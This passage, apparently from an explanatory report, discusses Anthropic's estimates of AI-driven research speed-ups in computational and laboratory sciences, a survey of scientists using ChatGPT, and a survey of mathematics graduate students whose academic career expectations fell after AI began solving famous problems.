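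The AI companies' own studies show the same division between kinds of research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI could raise scientific output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic*, a news report on the study, gives the main estimates:

| Field | With present AI, if everyone used it | If AI did all the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
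| Computational fields | About 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Laboratory sciences | 1.4 times (chemistry) | 3 to 4 times |

Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. If AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would limit a single project's speed-up to 2.5 times. Anthropic's estimate is higher, perhaps because its model keeps the research budget constant, so money saved on other tasks could pay for more laboratory work. Anthropic sells AI, and its estimates leave out some of the cost of equipment and materials. They still suggest that the gap between fields will widen as AI improves, from about 1.4-fold now to about fourfold or fivefold.

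Scientists who use AI heavily are hopeful about its effects. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had all signed up to use ChatGPT, so they are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than other scientists. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, which rarely delay an experiment.

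### Mathematicians felt the change within months

Mathematics has few slow steps once the thinking is done. It needs no laboratory, and computers can now check many proofs. If the speed of change always depended on how fast institutions adapt, mathematicians should have felt little change in 2026, since universities had no time to reorganise after AI began to solve famous problems.

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and recent PhDs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted by three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff. About 70 per cent said the chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen "over the last couple of months", and 9 per cent said it had risen. Research motivation had fallen for 77 per cent and risen for 10 per cent.

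The sample is not representative, because people chose whether to take part and those with worries may have been more likely to answer. But even if people whose prospects had worsened were three times as likely to respond as those whose prospects had improved, the first group would still be more than twice as large as the second after correcting for that difference.

The main change in those months was in mathematicians' expectations. A doctorate takes about five years, and universities usually plan appointments many months ahead, so the number of jobs is very unlikely to have changed as quickly. People can respond to a capability as soon as they hear of it, without waiting for products, budgets or rules. Someone choosing a career can start to adjust after one summer's news, while institutions may take a decade.

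Some working habits had also changed. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 54 per cent of those who described how they used AI had used it to prove particular results, and 13 per cent to produce complete proofs. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would give the problem to an AI model and solve it first. Among all respondents, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to.
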